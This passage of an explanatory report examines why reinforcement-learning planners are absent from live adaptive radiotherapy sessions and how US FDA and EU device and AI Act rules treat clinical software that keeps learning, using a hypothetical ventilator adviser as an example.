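Searches of the web, PubMed and a preprint server on 6 December 2026 found no report of an RL agent planning or guiding treatment during a live adaptive session. They did not cover trial registries or news reports, so they could have missed a trial in progress.

In the nearest example, another abstract for ESTRO (2026), Ghislain, Loÿen and colleagues tested RL for proton treatment of a lung tumour. A proton beam delivers its dose in thousands of small spots, arranged in layers at different depths. The researchers used the patient's planning scan to train a separate agent for each layer. At each step, the agent could move the beam in one of four directions or deliver a spot of radiation.

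On a later scan of the same patient, the agents made a new plan in 54 seconds. With a prescribed dose of 60 Gy, 95% of the target received at least 52.8 Gy, compared with 34.3 Gy if staff had reused the original plan. The new dose was much higher, but still only 88% of the prescription. Saarland's minimum for prostate treatment is 95%, which would be 57 Gy here. The abstract also doesn't compare the agents' plan with one made by ordinary optimisation on the later scan, which would be the most useful comparison. Its title describes the method as "real-time", but the test used a scan without breathing motion, and no patient received the plan.

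### Which explanations hold up

Slow computing is now a much weaker explanation for the absence of RL from live sessions than it once was. Yang's head-and-neck agent took 12 minutes per plan, but according to the under-one-second paper, some RL planners need 80 to 100 seconds, including refinement by ordinary planning software. *A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning* (Shaffer, Mudireddy and St‐Aubin, 2026) describes agents meant to replace the conventional optimiser for prostate arc plans altogether. Developers can also finish the slow training before the session, as Madondo and colleagues did with their patient-specific agents. Computing time still matters for some arc and proton plans, but it doesn't explain why clinics never use a trained agent for simpler ones.

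Review time limits the benefit of a faster planner, as the Amsterdam data and a change at Saarland both show. Physicians at Saarland used to draw the back wall of the rectum by hand. Using a simple geometric rule to derive it from the rest of the rectum's outline cut the average adaptation time from 16.0 to 10.5 minutes. That saving, which needed no machine learning, is about twice what an instant planner would achieve in Amsterdam.

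This pattern does not hold everywhere. In the colon cancer sessions, replanning took 5.3 minutes and outlining took 6.5, and in the MR-guided sessions for cervical cancer, planning and checks took longer than outlining. Cui, Chan and Zheng (2026) warn against naming one bottleneck for all clinics in *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy*. Review time can explain why sessions are long, but because it affects every kind of planner equally, it can't explain why clinics choose ordinary optimisation over RL.

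Staffing also limits how many patients can have an adaptive session. Sessions need trained people, and therapists in Utrecht treated between 68 and 203 fractions, depending on the cancer, before their adaptation times improved. Cui and colleagues write that the need for human oversight makes adaptive treatment hard to expand. An RL planner would ease the staff shortage only if it reduced the work of checking. Chow, in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*, notes that software still has difficulty outlining the target in places such as the head and neck, where the task requires clinical interpretation as well as a clear image.

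A better explanation for the absence of trained RL planners is that clinics already have a good alternative. Ethos starts from an ordered list of clinical goals. As it optimises a plan, it checks how well the plan meets them and adjusts the mathematical objectives to improve the result. Staff in Amsterdam chose the new plan over the original in all but one of 744 sessions, and Saarland staff did so in 947 of 950. These figures show that ordinary optimisation reliably produces plans that clinics are willing to use. They do not show that the plans were the best possible, because the only alternative was a plan made for another day's anatomy. An RL planner would have to produce better plans, or equally good ones that need less checking, from the same scans and outlines. None of the RL planning studies described here has tested this in a live session.

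An agent that learned online, from patients, could not explore different treatments safely. Training it beforehand with planning software largely avoids this problem, but the software calculates only the dose, and a tumour's response is much harder to predict. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* concludes that clinical use of RL in cancer depends on reliable simulators, careful off-policy evaluation and safety testing.

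Late outcomes would also slow down online learning. Amsterdam's 744 sessions gave 744 chances to see whether staff accepted a plan, but only 30 patients to follow for recurrence. If a patient's cancer returns, it is hard to tell which of about 25 sessions contributed, especially since the patients were also due to receive internal radiotherapy. The calculated dose and the staff's approval are available within minutes, but neither measures survival. Even for ordinary adaptive treatment, the link between better doses and better outcomes is uncertain. *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Shirai, Kishi and colleagues, 2026) included 127 studies, but only 12 were clinical studies that reported patient outcomes, and only one of those was randomised.

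A policy that changes between patients is also hard to check for quality. The checks that Shirai and colleagues describe apply to one plan at a time. A second program recalculates the dose, and clinics commonly require at least 95% of the points compared to agree within set limits. Suppose an agent updates its policy overnight and starts to accept 3 Gy more to the rectum in exchange for a more even dose to the tumour. The next morning's plan could still pass the dose check, because the machine would deliver what the plan specified. To notice the change, a physicist would have to run the updated agent on a fixed set of past cases and compare its plans with the earlier version's. That is feasible overnight but not between two patients, and no published study appears to have tried it in adaptive radiotherapy. How much such a system may change without new approval is also a legal question.

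## Medical device rules for software that keeps learning

In the United States, a radiotherapy planning program that changed its own policy overnight would be a medical device, and its maker would need the regulator's agreement to that kind of change. The same applies to most of the bedside agents described so far. Regulators in the US and the European Union let devices change after approval, but mainly in ways the maker has described and can test.

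### When advice counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if it helps to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency last revised on 29 January, software is exempt only if it passes all four parts of a test:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
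2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It gives clinicians recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Most intensive-care agents fail the first part because the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings are a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. In the agency's examples, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. Software that detects sepsis and alerts staff is a device, as is software that makes a radiotherapy plan from a CT scan, even if a clinician reviews the plan.

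To pass the fourth part, a maker should explain which data the software uses, how the developers built and tested it, and what patient information is missing. No explanation is enough for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the FDA assumes the clinician will probably not have time to check it. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it expects to be worse in urgent decisions.

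The FDA has still not defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A vasopressor dose for a patient in shock would almost certainly qualify, but a ventilator change that could wait an hour might not. However, a commentary in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many healthcare settings.

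A maker could improve its chances of meeting the third part by offering several treatments, as Tang and colleagues' agent does, because the FDA accepts ranked lists of options. But a list doesn't make the decision less urgent, and the software would still be analysing monitor data.

Software that fails the test can still be sold if its maker satisfies the FDA that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Passing the test does not show that clinicians will catch errors, since the doctors in the simulated intensive care unit missed some even without a time limit.

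### Approving future changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: a list of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined. The current version (2025) keeps this structure.

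The 2024 text covers software that updates itself automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes the 2025 version as covering it too. A plan can allow different changes at different hospitals or for different patients. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that makers limit how far the software can change and discuss the plan with the agency before applying.

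The protocol should keep test data away from the developers and set pass marks in advance. The maker should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, and must not release an update that fails. These are recommendations, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the agency can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek a court order.

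One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker's plan is to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, using data from individual hospitals. The maker collects the data, checks the retrained software against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and releases the update only at the hospitals concerned, so it doesn't need a new authorisation. In a second scenario, the maker has to use a different reference standard (the benchmark for a correct answer) from the one in its plan. It needs a new authorisation, even though the plan listed the change to the software.

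Choosing a reference standard is especially difficult for a treatment policy. To test a retrained X-ray reader, a maker can use X-rays that experts have already labelled. Past records don't show the correct ventilator setting, so the maker has to collect outcomes under the new policy or rely on off-policy evaluation.

### Two European laws

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Both classes need certification from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The notified body also assesses substantial changes to the software.

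The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI. As adopted, the high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. This is decision oversight, since Article 14 does not require the system to learn from overrides.

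The ability to override the software also helps only if clinicians feel free to use it. Legal liability could discourage a doctor from either overriding or following the software, but the simulated-ward experiment did not measure this.

Two other articles deal with learning more directly:

- **Article 15** requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased output affects the data used for later training.
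- **Article 43** exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker planned and documented them at the first one.

The 2017 device regulation has no matching exemption. A notified body may therefore still have to assess a change that the AI Act allows.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for high-risk AI in regulated products.

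One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. A maker that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Without a standard for Article 14, a ventilator company now has to interpret the article for itself.

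### One ventilator adviser in three versions

Suppose a company sells a program that reads data from a patient's ventilator and monitor every few minutes and recommends new settings, which staff accept or reject. The program analyses repeated measurements, so all three versions below count as medical devices in the US.

| Version | United States | European Union | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
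| Fixed policy | FDA authorisation, and a new one for any significant change | Certification by a notified body, and AI Act duties from August 2028 | How much evidence from patients regulators would require |
| Policy retrained every quarter | Authorisation with a change plan, and a successful test before each release | The same, with the retraining planned and documented at the first assessment | Whether the notified body must also assess each retrained policy |
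| Preference model updated after each decision | Authorisation with a plan for automatic changes within set limits | The same, with measures against feedback loops | Whether every update counts as a change, and how to test it |

If the company retrains the fixed policy on logged overrides and has no change plan, it will probably need a new authorisation. In the EU, a hospital that retrained the program itself could take on the maker's duties, which Article 25 of the AI Act gives to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

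The second version resembles the FDA's example, and the law on it is fairly clear, at least in the US. The difficulty is getting enough evidence every three months. Suppose 25% of ventilated patients die, and the company wants to show that an update raises the death rate by no more than five percentage points. If the old and updated policies are equally good, the company would need about 1,200 patients on each to have an 80% chance of showing this. IntelliLung's developers plan to include 530 patients in their entire prospective study. The FDA does not prescribe this margin, and a quicker but less reliable measure, such as oxygen levels, would require fewer patients.

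The third version learns in the same way as VDSS. A unit that made 100 ventilator adjustments a day could produce 100 slightly different versions of the program in that time, and nobody could test each one on patients first. Most updates would be too small to matter individually. But if each acceptance moved the preferred PEEP by 0.05 cmH₂O, 100 acceptances in the same direction would move it by 5 cmH₂O, which is a large change for some patients.

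The company could make this version easier to approve by limiting what it learns. If the program could only choose among 12 fixed styles of adjustment, the company could test all 12 before release and keep the safety limits outside the part that learns. It would also have to test any mixtures of styles the program could use. Regulators might then treat a switch between styles as a setting of the approved device, much like the parotid switch in Yang's radiotherapy planner. They might instead treat it as an automatic modification, since the FDA's 2024 text includes devices that adapt continuously to new data. The text does not clearly distinguish such a setting from a modification.

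### Looking for an authorised device that learns in use

Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device, citing a statement by FDA official Jessica Paulsen the month before. The agency had authorised change plans, but the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms did not change during use.

More recent figures show that even planned changes are uncommon. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a change plan. The reported figures do not show how many of the 43 plans allow automatic updates, so we cannot tell from them whether the FDA has, since Paulsen's statement, authorised a device that learns in use.

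### Do the rules prevent useful learning?

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and suspect unidentified barriers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Delayed updates can also affect patients. If staff discover in January that the ventilator adviser handles one group of patients badly, a company that releases updates quarterly may not correct the policy until April.

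For the agents described so far, though, missing evidence is a bigger obstacle than the rules on updates. No trial described so far has shown that the sepsis and ventilator agents help patients, and a regulator would still ask whether they do even if their policies never changed. Looser rules on updates would help most where a maker has already shown that the first version works and can quickly measure the effect of a change, as with blood glucose.

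According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked in August whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Such devices could include systems built from language models, such as VDSS. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is a discussion paper, not a proposed change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

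Monitoring would work well for errors that appear within hours, such as low glucose after too much insulin, but it would be slow to detect a change in survival. If an update to the ventilator adviser raised mortality from 25% to 30%, the company would need about 1,250 patients on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, the update would have caused about 60 extra deaths.
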